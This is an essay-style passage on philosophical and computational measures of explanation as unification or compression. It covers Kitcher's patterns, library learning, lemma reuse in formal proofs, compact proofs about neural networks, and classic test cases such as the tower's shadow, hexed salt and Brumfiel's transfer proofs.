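Aksenov and colleagues also propose scores for single entries. One, which they call "taste", divides an entry's unwrapped length by its wrapped length. This is close to a unification score, but a mere abbreviation can score extremely high. One entry in mathlib is 7 tokens long and unpacks to about 10⁴⁸ symbols, which gives a ratio of over 10⁴⁷, although the entry adds almost nothing. The other score, "interest", divides the length of a proof by the length of the statement it proves. They show how to inflate it using the theorem that a formal system contains no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols. There is such a theorem for every *k*, and any proof of it needs at least on the order of √*k* symbols. Logicians can describe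 some gigantic values of *k* very briefly, so the ratio for those values is enormous.

Their remedy borrows from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An entry would score well if it compresses a lot itself or if other high-scoring entries depend on it. This is a sensible way to demote idle abbreviations, but it needs two more weights, one for combining the two scores and one for how far to follow the dependencies. A companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026), suggests that AI agents exploring mathematics should look for compressible areas, because these are the most likely to be "fruitful and explicable".

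### Programs that look for shared routines

Finding good definitions automatically is an established problem in computer science, called *library learning*. A program searches many other programs for recurring pieces and turns them into shared routines. A routine with adjustable parameters is much like one of Kitcher's patterns with dummy letters, and each call to it supplies a filling.

The usual score is simple. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, write it as

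*CU* = Σ |*h*| · occ(*h*),

where |*h*| is the size of a routine *h* and occ(*h*) is the number of programs that contain it, leaving out cases where it appears only inside another chosen routine. A routine of 6 operations that occurs in 10 programs adds 60 to the total. The formula doesn't subtract the cost of storing the routine, so the researchers also limit how many routines their program may keep. They prove that finding even the single best routine is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Practical systems therefore settle for a good library, and their scores show only how short someone has managed to make the corpus.

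DreamCoder, an influential early system, built its library by compressing solutions to small programming problems and discarded routines that helped with only one problem. Its successor, Stitch, starts with very general patterns and fills in the details. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) reports that Stitch made test programs 2.55 to 11.57 times shorter in 0.19 to 60.16 seconds, on problems so large that DreamCoder ran out of time.

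Later systems work on ordinary software, where length alone is a poor guide. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, give the example of Perl golf, a game in which programmers write the shortest Perl program they can, with notoriously unreadable results. Their system, Librarian, has a language model propose several ways of rewriting a group of programs around a shared library. It keeps the version with the shortest description, as long as it passes at least as many tests as the original.

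Librarian measures the length of a text as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a second language model assigns to the text, rather than by counting characters. This is a description length because an efficient code gives short codewords to probable texts. On ten collections of solutions to programming contests, Librarian reduced the description length by 47% but the number of tokens by only 34%. The rewritten programs passed 90.67% of their tests, 6.33 percentage points more than the originals. The average library had about ten functions, each called about five times on average, though 38% of the functions were called only once.

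Using a language model probably makes the chosen code more readable, because the model assigns high probability to code that resembles what people usually write, and strange but very short programs score badly. But the score then depends on the reader's habits, since conventional text gets a shorter description length than unconventional text, however clear the latter is. This makes the score partly a measure of familiarity, which Friedman and Hempel had good reasons to reject.

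*ReLay* (2026), a system that learns reusable routines for designing analog chips, adds explicit rules for readability. It scores a routine by the tokens it saves, minus those needed to call, define and import it. A routine can also have at most eight parameters, and at least three programs from three independent design groups must use it. These limits seem reasonable, but they are judgments about engineers and don't follow from description length.

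People also don't seem to choose routines by compressing what they have already seen. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from a few basic shapes and operations. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse later. In one experiment, each new target extended an earlier one, so compressing past solutions was a good strategy. In the other, groups of four targets shared a hidden component, and the best helpers were those that would shorten later patterns. The researchers found that people's choices reflected how the tasks were generated, and that models compressing only past solutions could not account for those choices.

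This is an empirical example of Wilkenfeld's curve-fitting problem. Compressing the accepted corpus measures how well a definition organizes existing results, but people may value the definition for the results they expect it to organize later. A score could account for this only by including a forecast of future results, and different forecasts would give different scores.

### Lemmas that save space and lemmas that don't

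A lemma shortens a proof in the same way a routine shortens a program, because a mathematician can prove it once and then cite it wherever it is needed. Logicians call this use of an intermediate claim a *cut*. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that one can always remove the cuts from a proof in standard systems of logic, but the result may be far longer. In 1984 the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of a proof that takes a few pages with lemmas but could not fit in the physical universe without them.

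Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, used this to measure how well proofs exploit their own repetition. The method removes every intermediate claim from a proof, then looks for identical pieces that would be worth proving once and reusing. A claim is worth naming if

(*u* − 1) · |*p*| > *u* + 1,

where *u* is the number of times the proof uses the claim and |*p*| is the size of the claim's own proof. A ten-step argument used three times qualifies, since 20 is more than 4. An argument used only once never does.

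Aryal compared about 143,000 proofs in mathlib, which human contributors wrote and reviewed, with about 26,000 from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. The mathlib proofs achieved 73% of the shortening available to them, and the AI-written proofs 31%. Some of this gap comes from automated commands, which fill proofs with repetitive material that no author could organize. Among proofs that don't use such commands, the figures were 86% for mathlib and 55% for the AI-written proofs. In human research projects that hadn't gone through mathlib's polishing, they were 61% and 82%. Intermediate claims made 40% of the AI-written proofs longer, compared with 13% in mathlib.

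These percentages make the difference sound larger than it is. Most proofs contain little that can be compressed, on average about 3% of their length in mathlib and 8% in OpenAI's library. The claims in OpenAI's proofs save slightly more per proof than those in mathlib when arranged as well as possible. Their share is lower because OpenAI's proofs contain more repetition.

Aryal also found that 74% of the intermediate claims in mathlib are used exactly once, which is a greater problem for description length. These claims save no space and usually make the proof slightly longer. Presumably the contributors included them because they make a proof easier to write or follow. If so, a score that rewarded only brevity would favor deleting about three quarters of the intermediate claims in one of the best-edited collections of formal proofs.

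The method also misses the most important kind of lemma. Mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form and apply it to different cases, but the method counts two pieces of proof as the same only if they are identical. Aryal notes that research on *cut introduction*, the search for useful lemmas that a proof lacks, aims at this generality, but nobody has measured it on such a large scale.

*Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) comes closer to Kitcher's patterns by compressing the structure of proofs separately from the formulas in them. It does this for Metamath, another large collection of formal proofs. When part of a proof's structure recurs, a rule can name it and leave gaps for the parts that differ. Kitcher's patterns involve both structure and formulas, but the paper leaves open whether proofs that compress well in structure also have formulas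 that compress well.

### Short proofs about neural networks

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have also used the length of a proof to gauge understanding. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but requires no knowledge of how it works. Someone who knows how it works should be able to skip most cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each had learned to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

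The researchers first worked out that the networks give much more weight to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight. They turned this account into 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy, and estimated the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations it requires. They also counted the *unexplained dimensions*, the quantities one would still have to look up in the network after accepting the explanation behind the proof.

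| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

Checking every input means running the network on 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. The second proof is about four million times shorter. It relies on the fact that if these networks answer correctly on certain simple sequences, they must also answer correctly on related, more varied ones. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about what the approximations leave out, which is why they guarantee so much less.

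Across all the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This supports the idea that understanding shortens proofs, but the test is not very independent, because the same people wrote the explanations and built the short proofs from them. Nobody checked whether reading a short proof helped someone else understand a network. Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

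"Length" here means the number of operations a proof requires, not the length of its description, as in Kolmogorov complexity. The instruction "run the network on every input" takes one line to write, so the brute-force proof has one of the shortest descriptions even though it requires many operations. Counting operations therefore corrects the mistake that made bare axioms look like the best description of mathematics. But a proof can be short and guarantee almost nothing, so the method must also measure how much a proof guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, in which a good explanation gives more of one without losing any of the other. Some pairs of proofs remain unranked on this account, just as some sets of patterns did on Kitcher's. The second proof in the table guarantees more than the third but takes sixteen times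 as many operations, and the method doesn't determine whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra operations.

The method is also hard to extend to larger networks. When an explanation leaves out small, apparently random details, the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. The resulting error bounds grow from one part of the network to the next until the guarantee is worthless, even if the real errors are tiny. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, intelligible reason why the errors stay small.

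*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to build such proofs without a person having to interpret each network by hand. A crosscoder describes the activity in many layers of a network with a single list of features. The paper shows how to turn that description into a proof, and finds that much of the error comes from several features acting on the same artificial neuron at once. The researchers then trained crosscoders to avoid this on a small language model that writes children's stories. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, the new crosscoders preserved about 60% of the performance of the network components studied, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders. The researchers obtained meaningful guarantees for single components of this kind, but not for the whole model.

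## Testing the measure on backward and irrelevant derivations

Counting patterns or bits is useful only if the count can be used to identify derivations that explain nothing. Hempel's model counts two such derivations as explanations, one of a tower's height from its shadow and one of salt's dissolving from a magician's spell. Kitcher claimed that unification excludes both without mentioning causes. His method is to take the derivations scientists accept, add the bad one or substitute it for a good one, and show that the new set needs more patterns or yields fewer conclusions.

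Kitcher compares only the derivations closest to the bad one, and admits that a more radical rearrangement of science might include the bad derivation and unify just as well. In that case, he concludes, people were wrong to think that the derivation explains nothing. This commitment is brave, and anyone who wants a score that doesn't depend on the reader should welcome it, because it gives the score priority over readers' judgments when the two disagree.

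### Ten heights

A tower usually has its present height because someone designed it that way and little has changed it since. Kitcher calls the pattern behind this explanation *origin-and-development*. An argument that follows it starts from the conditions in which an object came into being, derives its original size, and then accounts for later changes to derive its present size. For a tower, the first premises describe the designer's intentions. Mountain ranges, stars and animals have more complicated histories, but Kitcher takes the pattern to be the same.

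The *shadow* pattern derives an object's height by multiplying the length of its shadow by the tangent of the sun's elevation. When the sun is 45 degrees up, a tower that casts a 30-metre shadow is 30 metres tall.

In an invented example, a corpus contains the heights of ten objects. People know how all ten originated and have measured the shadows of six. The middle column of the table shows what each set of patterns yields. The last column shows the same for a case where people know the origins of only seven objects, and the six with measured shadows include the other three.

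| | Patterns | Heights derived, ten origins known | Heights derived, seven origins known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origins only | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Shadows only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 2 | 10 | 10 |

When people know all ten origins, adding the shadow pattern to the origin pattern yields no new conclusions, so Kitcher's principle C ranks the origin pattern alone above the two together. Replacing the origin pattern with the shadow pattern loses four conclusions. C settles this second comparison only if the origin pattern is at least as stringent as the shadow pattern, and his principle T can't establish that because the two patterns have different steps. Kitcher doesn't address this point. If we grant him equal stringency, the origin pattern ranks higher in both comparisons and the backward derivation is excluded.

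If we know the origins of only seven objects, we can derive seven heights from one pattern or ten from two. C does not rank these options. If an extra pattern counts against a systematization as much as two extra conclusions count for it, adding the shadow pattern is an improvement, but if it counts as much as four, it is not. Admitting the shadow pattern for the three objects of unknown origin also admits it for the other three with measured shadows, because a systematization must include every acceptable derivation that fits its patterns. Shadows would then also explain the heights of towers for which we have the builders' plans.

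Gijsbers, who raised this objection, says such a situation is not far-fetched. An archaeologist with aerial photographs of a ruined city might work out hundreds of heights from shadows but know nothing about the builders' intentions, and few plausible weights would exclude the shadow pattern in that case. Gijsbers thinks Kitcher can avoid the objection only by assuming that all the information is available. That would be a large concession, because Kitcher's measure was supposed to apply to what people actually accept.

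There is an easier way for the origin pattern to yield all ten heights again. Once people have measured the shadow, they accept that the tower is 30 metres high. If they also accept that its height hasn't changed, they accept that its builders made it 30 metres high, and this can serve as the premise about origins. Kitcher, unlike Friedman, does not ask where the evidence for a premise came from. But the derivation merely infers the original height from the measured height and then the present height from the original, which is little better than deriving the height from itself.

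*Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding* (Mulnix 2011) defends Kitcher with a reply by the philosopher Todd Jones. Even when nobody knows a tower's history, people can partly derive its height from the premise that somebody built it to some height and it has stayed that way. The words "somebody" and "some height" are placeholders that indicate what to look for. Jones argues that this partial derivation unifies better than an exact one from the tower's shadow, because it requires no new pattern. His argument doesn't fit the measure, though it fairly describes how historians work. "The tower is 30 metres high" and "the tower has some height its builders gave it" are different conclusions, and C does not allow a vague conclusion to stand in for an exact one. Jones needs a score that gives partial credit and a rule for how much to give.

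### Shadows that objects could cast

Kitcher's argument against the shadow pattern relies on some objects having no shadow, but he saw that a critic could get around this. A tower in the dark still has a disposition to cast a shadow of a certain length if lit from a certain angle, and one can derive its height from that disposition and the laws of optics. This *dispositional-shadow* pattern applies even to unlit objects.

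Kitcher then helps the critic extend it. A thin, transparent sheet of glass would cast a shadow if someone coated it with something opaque, a glowing object would cast one if someone blocked its own light, and a galaxy would cast one on a big enough imaginary screen. An embryologist can explain the surface area of an embryo's primitive gut by how it formed, so the critic has to imagine unrolling the gut and lighting it. For the width of a DNA molecule, the critic imagines coating the molecule and irradiating it, as in electron microscopy.

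The critic's pattern now refers to objects that would cast a shadow if lit, or if coated, or if unrolled, and so on. Kitcher says that this list is not a projectable predicate, so the critic has many patterns rather than one. If we count them separately, deriving an object's dimensions from its origin takes fewer patterns than deriving them from its shadow.

The origin-and-development pattern may be open to the same complaint. Its premises about origins can concern an architect's drawings, the collision of continents or the division of cells. Kitcher adds in a note that they must also cover general constraints that keep a system near equilibrium, as the bonds in DNA do. Written out in full, the pattern is also a list joined by "or". If people find the list of origins natural and the list of dispositions artificial, it is presumably because they already regard a thing's origin as a cause of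 its size. The ban on artificial patterns would then depend on the causal judgement that unification was supposed to produce.

Gijsbers has a related worry about the dispositions themselves. Saying that an electron has a certain mass seems to imply how it would accelerate under a force, and such claims about what *would* happen are closely connected with causes and laws. If the corpus contains them from the start, it contains some causal information before anyone counts a pattern. Kitcher could forbid dispositions, which would also remove the critic's pattern, but he would have to remove them from the rest of science as well.

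James Woodward, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that Kitcher's solution depends on an accident. Even if every object did cast enough shadows for someone to work out all its dimensions, the shadows would not explain why it has those dimensions. A unificationist might answer that scientists discover the direction of explanation, so a measure of explanation ought to depend on facts about the world. This seems right for facts about the laws of nature, but much less so for facts about how objects happen to be lit.

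Kitcher's approach does better with two shadows that meet on a floor and then move apart in new directions. Deriving a shadow's movements from the object that casts it also works for single shadows, so it covers more cases than explaining one shadow's change of direction by its meeting with the other.

Kitcher also has a good answer to Bas van Fraassen, who described a context in which the shadow seems to explain the tower's height. If the builder wanted a shadow of a certain length at a certain time of day, mentioning that length is informative when someone asks why the tower is so tall. Kitcher replies that the listener learns about the builder's plans from this remark. The full derivation runs from those plans to the tower's height, so it is an ordinary origin-and-development explanation, and the derivation that uses only optics still doesn't explain the height.

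### Running the laws backwards

The strongest case against Kitcher comes from Barnes (1992), who argued in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* that the theory is "intrinsically unable" to account for the direction of explanation. One of Barnes's examples is a closed system that obeys Newton's laws, such as the solar system treated in isolation. Given the planets' masses and the forces between them, one can use these laws to derive the planets' positions in a century from their present positions and velocities, or their present positions from their positions and velocities in a century.

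The reason is that Newton's second law, *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = *F*(*x*), keeps its form if we replace *t* with −*t*. Velocity changes sign, but acceleration, the rate of change of velocity, changes sign twice and so is unchanged. Planets in a film shown in reverse would still obey the same laws. Most people would say that the earlier state explains the later one and not the reverse, but derivations in both directions use the same laws and the same number and kind of premises.

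Gijsbers generalizes this into a pattern he calls *end-and-regression*, which rivals origin-and-development. It derives an object's earlier state from its final state and the changes that led there. Neither pattern can derive the state it starts from, so neither has an advantage.

Oddly, Kitcher's own principles favour patterns that run in only one direction in time, without favouring the right direction. Take the pattern "the system is in state *S* at time *t*; the laws are *L*; therefore it is in state *S*′ at time *t* + *d*", and suppose for simplicity that the system has no first or last moment. The filling instructions might allow only positive values of *d*, only negative values, or both. Each version yields the state at every moment. By T, either one-way version is more stringent than the two-way version because it allows fewer values of *d*, so C ranks both one-way versions above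 it. But C doesn't rank the one-way versions against each other. A version that fixed *d* at exactly one day would rank higher still, which suggests that the high ranking of one-way patterns has little to do with causes.

Description length doesn't show which facts explain which, either. If a corpus contains six heights, six shadows and the elevation of the sun, we can store the heights and compute the shadows, or store the shadows and compute the heights. If each number takes 10 bits, both methods replace 60 bits with a short formula.

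Some philosophers would accept this result. Woodward mentions the view that fundamental physics doesn't distinguish between the two directions, so a good measure shouldn't either. That may be true of the planets, but Kitcher can't rely on it, because he claimed to derive people's ordinary judgements about causes from unification. Anyone who bases a score on this view would also have to give up the usual verdict on the tower or find another basis for it.

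In one of two further replies, Jones argues that patterns come in families, and that the forward Newtonian pattern gains from its resemblance to the whole family of origin-and-development explanations. This reply requires a rule for when two patterns belong to one family, and even a rule for when two derivations share one pattern was hard to find. A critic can also construct a family of backward patterns, as Gijsbers does.

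His other reply is better. Backward patterns need premises about later states, so nobody can use them to derive the future. They often fail for the past too, because traces of earlier events disappear as entropy increases. Suppose two cups of coffee, one at 90°C and the other at 60°C, are left in a room at 20°C, and the difference between each cup and the room halves every 20 minutes. After four hours the difference has halved twelve times, from 70 degrees to about 0.02 in one cup and from 40 degrees to about 0.01 in the other. A thermometer that reads to a tenth of a degree shows 20.0°C for both. One can derive these readings from the starting temperatures, but nobody could use them to work out how hot either cup was at the start.

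The two patterns differ in what they yield, regardless of any prior opinion about causes, but the difference depends on how coarse the records are. If the corpus contained the exact state of every molecule in the coffee and the room, someone with enough computing power could run the laws backwards and recover both temperatures. The difference also doesn't arise for the planets, since astronomers can work out the dates of ancient eclipses from modern observations.

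Kitcher therefore has a problem whether people know a lot or a little. If the corpus has gaps, derivations from shadows can be admitted for objects whose origins are unknown. If we fill the gaps to exclude those derivations, as Gijsbers says Kitcher must, the backward pattern has all the premises it needs and does as well as the forward one.

Unificationists can also accept some backward explanations. Fry (2015), in *Backwards Explanation and Unification*, argues that such explanations are possible for certain systems. They are brittle because they fail if the later event does not occur, and Fry thinks this is partly why people don't accept them about the actual world. A planet's position next century won't explain anything about today if a passing star disturbs the orbit first. This brittleness helps explain people's reluctance, but it doesn't change the score, since a corpus already contains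 whatever later events its derivations mention.

### A bonus for causes

Schurz and Lambert add a theory of causes to the body of knowledge, give a bonus to arguments from causes to effects, and penalize arguments from effects to causes. They don't fix the amounts, but the penalty has to be large. In the example with seven known origins, suppose deriving each height normally adds *g* to the score and the penalty for a backward derivation is *c*. The three extra heights then add 3(*g* − *c*), which is a gain unless *c* is at least as large as *g*.

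With a large enough deduction from the score, it matches the usual verdict on the tower because somebody entered that verdict beforehand. Gijsbers points out that this abandons Kitcher's hope of deriving causes from unification. Schurz agrees that unification can't identify causes among single events. In a passage that Mulnix quotes, he considers a strict law on which *A* happens if and only if *B* does, and only *A* causes *B*. Any third event is then correlated with *A* exactly as strongly as with *B*, so explaining *B* by *A* unifies no better than explaining *A* by *B*.

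Schurz doesn't regard this as a defeat, because he thinks people accept *theories* of causes for their unifying power. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the measure depend on the audience again. Schurz and Lambert use the best causal theory available to the person or community concerned, so two communities that disagree about causes can give the same derivations different scores.

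### Hexed and hexable salt

Kitcher's test is much better at excluding irrelevant premises. Suppose ten samples of salt have dissolved in water, and a magician had hexed four of them. Chemists can derive all ten results from the molecular structure of salt and water and the forming and breaking of bonds. "All hexed salt dissolves in water" yields only the four results for the hexed samples. Using both patterns adds a pattern without yielding any more results, so the test excludes the one that mentions hexing.

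The critic next finds an irrelevant property that all salt has. Suppose a magician can hex anything just by thinking of it and muttering an incantation. All salt is then *hexable*, whether or not anyone hexes it. In the new derivation, a sample is hexable salt, someone put it in water, and hexable salt always dissolves in water, so the sample dissolved. This derivation covers all ten samples.

Kitcher considers two ways to fit the derivation into the rest of chemistry. One could first derive that all salt dissolves and then infer that all hexable salt does, but the second step is unnecessary because the first result already covers the sample. One could instead add "hexable" to every pattern in chemistry, but since everything is hexable, this would be as uninformative as adding that each substance is identical to itself. In both cases Kitcher appeals to a principle of simplification, by which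 people should drop redundant steps and uninformative clauses.

Kitcher has to add that principle to the four (U, C, T and R) by which he judges unifying power, because the word "hexable" adds no pattern, removes no conclusion and excludes no filling, and so does not change the original score. Description length penalizes an idle word automatically, because the word takes bits to write. The penalty is very small if the word appears once in a general pattern, which fits Kitcher's view. He thought the hexable derivation was less bad than the hexed one, and suggested in a note that idle clauses found throughout science might be harmless untidiness rather than a failure to explain.

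Schurz and Lambert's accounting removes the hexed salt at an earlier stage. Their way of breaking statements into relevant parts leaves out "all hexed salt dissolves" once a community accepts that all salt does, because the narrower law adds nothing. But a community that knew no chemistry and hexed every sample before testing it would have no results about unhexed salt. Neither accounting could then show that the spell was irrelevant. The community would need to test unhexed salt, because rearranging its existing beliefs could not supply the missing evidence.

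Woodward raises a difficulty for Kitcher's treatment of both the salt and the tower. Kitcher excludes each bad derivation because a rival set of derivations unifies better. But a derivation can belong to a less unifying set and still explain something. Galileo's law of falling bodies explains how a stone falls, though Newton's theory unifies far more, and Newton's theory explains the planets' orbits, though general relativity unifies more still. If only the best systematization explains, then Galileo's law and Newton's theory explain nothing, but if lesser systematizations explain to a lesser degree, then the spell explains to some degree why the salt dissolves.

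A numerical score makes the second option attractive because it can give every derivation some credit. People seem to want both a scale and a cut-off, with Galileo's law above the cut-off and the spell below it. But Kitcher's three factors don't indicate where the cut-off should be.

### The bald Rotarians

The spell fails because a broader law is available, but without one, an accidental regularity can raise the score. Gijsbers imagines that all we know about a town comes from a list of its inhabitants, which gives each person's clubs and whether he is bald. Every member of the local Rotary, a service club, is bald. John is a member, so we can derive that he is bald. But unless membership causes baldness, it doesn't explain why John is bald.

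Under Schurz and Lambert's rules, deriving an observation adds *g* to the score and assuming a hypothesis subtracts *h*, so the generalization about a club with *n* members changes the score by *ng* − *h*. If *h* is three times *g*, the generalization raises the score once the club has four members, and a club of 40 raises it by 37*g*. Counting bits gives a similar result. If half the town is bald, recording whether someone is bald takes one bit, so the generalization saves 40 bits, which may be more than it takes to state. Kitcher's principle C doesn't rank the two sets, because the new conclusions require a new pattern, but under any fixed weighting of conclusions against patterns, adding the Rotary pattern improves the score once the club is large enough.

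We can't distinguish laws from accidental generalizations by counting their instances. Gijsbers notes that some accidental generalizations have a huge number of instances, while Newton's first law, which is about bodies on which no force acts, may have none.

Kitcher might answer that "member of the Rotary" is not projectable, since meeting twenty bald members gives no reason to expect the next to be bald. But the same predicate would be good for generalizing about who attends Rotary meetings. And Kitcher himself observed that some accidental generalizations, such as "no emerald has a mass greater than 1,000 kilograms", contain no artificial predicates. Banning artificial vocabulary therefore won't exclude every accidental generalization.

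He could also say that biology explains baldness, so a richer corpus would make the Rotary pattern redundant. It would if the corpus contained the relevant biological facts about each member. But as in the problem of unknown origins, a pattern that explains nothing survives as long as people lack the information for a better one.

Kitcher also can't simply call the generalization that all the Rotarians are bald an accident, because he defines laws as the general premises that appear in explanations. Gijsbers attacks this definition with a second club, the Luxuriant Flowing Hair Club, which doesn't admit bald people. Nobody belongs to both clubs because all the Rotarians are bald. This is a good explanation, and Gijsbers supposes that a tornado has destroyed all other evidence about the town, so no deeper one is available. The baldness of the Rotarians therefore counts as a law by Kitcher's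 definition, which leaves no reason to deny that it explains John's baldness.

The example suggests that whether a generalization is explanatory depends on what one wants to explain. Being bald keeps people out of the hair club, but being a Rotarian doesn't make them bald. A score that adds up conclusions treats the two derivations alike.

Factor analysis is a real scientific counterpart to the Rotary list. Psychologists use it to summarize the correlations between people's results on different intelligence tests. In the simplest version, each test has a single number, its loading on a common factor *g*, and the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give a correlation of 0.4. Ten tests have 45 pairwise correlations, so ten numbers and one rule yield 45 results. As Woodward points out, it is doubtful that such a summary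 helps explain why people do well or badly on the tests. Yet it is an excellent unification by any of the measures considered so far.

### Causes first or explanations first

Salmon thought that to explain an event is to show how causes brought it about, and he tried to say what a cause is without relying on unification. On his account, a process is causal if it can carry a mark. A beam of light is a causal process because white light that passes through red glass stays red afterwards. A shadow can't carry a mark. Two processes interact causally if both change where they meet and the changes persist, as when billiard balls collide. The theory therefore correctly implies that the tower explains its shadow and not the reverse, because light travels past the tower to the ground and no causal process runs from the shadow to the tower.

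Salmon's theory does worse with the salt. Woodward describes a version in which a witch touches the salt with a wand. A continuous physical process runs from the wand to the salt to the dissolved ions, so the theory doesn't show that the spell is irrelevant. Similarly, a cue may leave chalk on a billiard ball, which passes some of it to the next ball. The first ball carries both chalk and momentum, but only the momentum explains how the second ball moves. By 1997 Salmon had accepted that tracing processes was not enough and that one also needs to know which factors change the outcome's probability.

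Each theory handles one of the standard tests well and the other badly. This is some evidence that the theories measure different things, but Kitcher disagreed. He held that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". In what he admits is a fanciful story, our remote ancestors began with unconnected beliefs and tried to organize them. They came to see some things as depending on others, and built this order into their language. Children have absorbed it ever since, and scientists keep revising it.

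Kitcher's main argument for this is about knowledge. Suppose we want to show that colliding makes two billiard balls change direction, but that meeting doesn't make their shadows change direction. Salmon proposed controlled experiments. If we keep the balls apart, the shadows don't meet either, and neither shadow changes direction, which seems to show that the meeting of the shadows matters. In the better experiment, we let the balls collide but shine a light on the floor to remove one shadow. The other shadow still changes direction, so the meeting was irrelevant. Kitcher asks how anyone knows that the second experiment is the right one, given that it introduces a new lamp. Scientists know because they already have opinions about what affects what. He argues that experiments can extend causal knowledge but don't show where it began.

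This is a serious challenge to Salmon, though Kitcher says it doesn't rule out the causal approach. It also applies to Kitcher. He thinks it absurd to suppose that individuals justify their causal beliefs by working out which patterns best unify everything they believe, so he attributes this work to the community. But, as Woodward objects, a community consists of individuals. Small children learn from experience what makes things happen, and many societies have known a great deal about causes without any explicit idea of a valid deduction, let alone of a stringent pattern. If nobody in such a society compares systematizations, it is hard to see how the society as a whole could.

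Salmon thought that an explanation that traces causes and one that applies a very general law can both be legitimate, with neither superior, as in his example of the balloon on the plane.

A theory can provide one kind of explanation without the other. Physicists can derive a very wide range of results from a few principles of quantum mechanics, including correlations between distant particles. Experiments have ruled out the kind of local causal mechanism Salmon would have wanted as an explanation of those correlations. He concluded that quantum mechanics provides unifying explanations but not, for the time being, causal ones.

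If that is right, a single number will leave out something people want to know. Salmon reports that Gemes, then his student, suggested that philosophers stop looking for one account of explanation and instead list the virtues a theory can have and assess each separately. Quantum mechanics would get a high mark for unification and a low one for mechanism. The Rotary list would also get a good mark for unification, but its separate mark for mechanism would show that nobody had found out why John is bald.

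## Checking the score against what people find explanatory

A precisely defined score can still measure something other than understanding. One check is whether people find the high-scoring derivations explanatory, and another is whether they can do more with them. The two checks can give different results, because people are poor judges of how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying.

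Experts' judgements are probably more trustworthy, especially when an expert has used rival methods for years and can say what is wrong with one of them.

### The shortcut Brumfiel refused

Hafner and Mancosu (2008), in *Beyond Unification*, tested Kitcher's account against a judgement of this kind by Gregory Brumfiel, a mathematician in real algebraic geometry. This field studies the solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities, and much of it also applies to number systems other than the real numbers. A *real closed field* is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare numbers, every positive number has a square root, and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The real numbers are one example. Another is the real algebraic numbers, which are the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. They include √2 but not π, so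 their number line has gaps.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics* describes three methods of proof that Brumfiel compared in a 1979 book. The methods are for proving *elementary* sentences, which mention only the numbers in a field, their arithmetic and their order.

- A mechanical procedure can decide any elementary sentence. For example, it replaces "some *x* satisfies *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" with "*b*² ≥ 4*c*", which no longer mentions *x*. Brumfiel noted that working out such a proof could be very tedious, or even physically impossible.
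- By the *transfer principle*, an elementary sentence that is true in one real closed field is true in all of them. A mathematician can therefore prove a theorem for the real numbers, by any method, and conclude that it holds everywhere.
- A mathematician can look for an argument that works in the same way in every real closed field, even if it uses tools that are not elementary.

Brumfiel refused to use transfer and gave only uniform arguments. He wrote that transfer proofs "may logically prove a result but they do not explain it", except in the case of the real numbers.

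A textbook theorem shows what he meant. If a cubic polynomial is negative at one point and positive at another, it has a root between them. For the real numbers, one argument is that a continuous curve can't get from below zero to above it without meeting zero, because the real line has no gaps. By transfer, the theorem also holds for the real algebraic numbers. But their line has gaps, so this argument can't explain why the theorem holds for them. A uniform proof starts from the fact that in any real closed field, a polynomial factors into linear pieces of the form *x* − *r* and quadratic pieces that never change sign. If the product changes sign between two points, one of the linear pieces must do so, and its *r* is the root.

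Kitcher's account seems to favour transfer, because all transfer proofs fit a single pattern:

1. *p* is an elementary sentence.
2. *p* is true of the real numbers.
3. Any elementary sentence that is true of one real closed field is true of them all.
4. Therefore, *p* is true of every real closed field.

This pattern yields every elementary theorem about real closed fields. It also passes Kitcher's 1981 test for spurious unification, because its conclusion is always about real closed fields, however far one relaxes the filling instructions. Uniform proofs of the same theorems need many different patterns. Hafner and Mancosu say the elementary theory unifies many scattered theorems, but Brumfiel finds proofs in that framework generally unexplanatory. Hafner and Mancosu conclude that Kitcher's model, as it stands, is incomplete.

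Kitcher could reply that the transfer pattern is too loose, since *p* can be any elementary sentence. His principle C does not rank one loose pattern above many strict ones, as the pea crosses showed, so strictly speaking no prediction about Brumfiel's case follows from his principles. That protects the account from this counterexample, but it also makes the score of little use to a mathematician choosing between the two methods.

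A better reply is that the pattern assumes its hardest premise, line 2, without proof. Someone still has to prove it separately for each theorem, and those proofs may have nothing in common. Kitcher's measure doesn't count this work. Schurz and Lambert's accounting would count each theorem about the real numbers as an assumption unless a further argument derived it.

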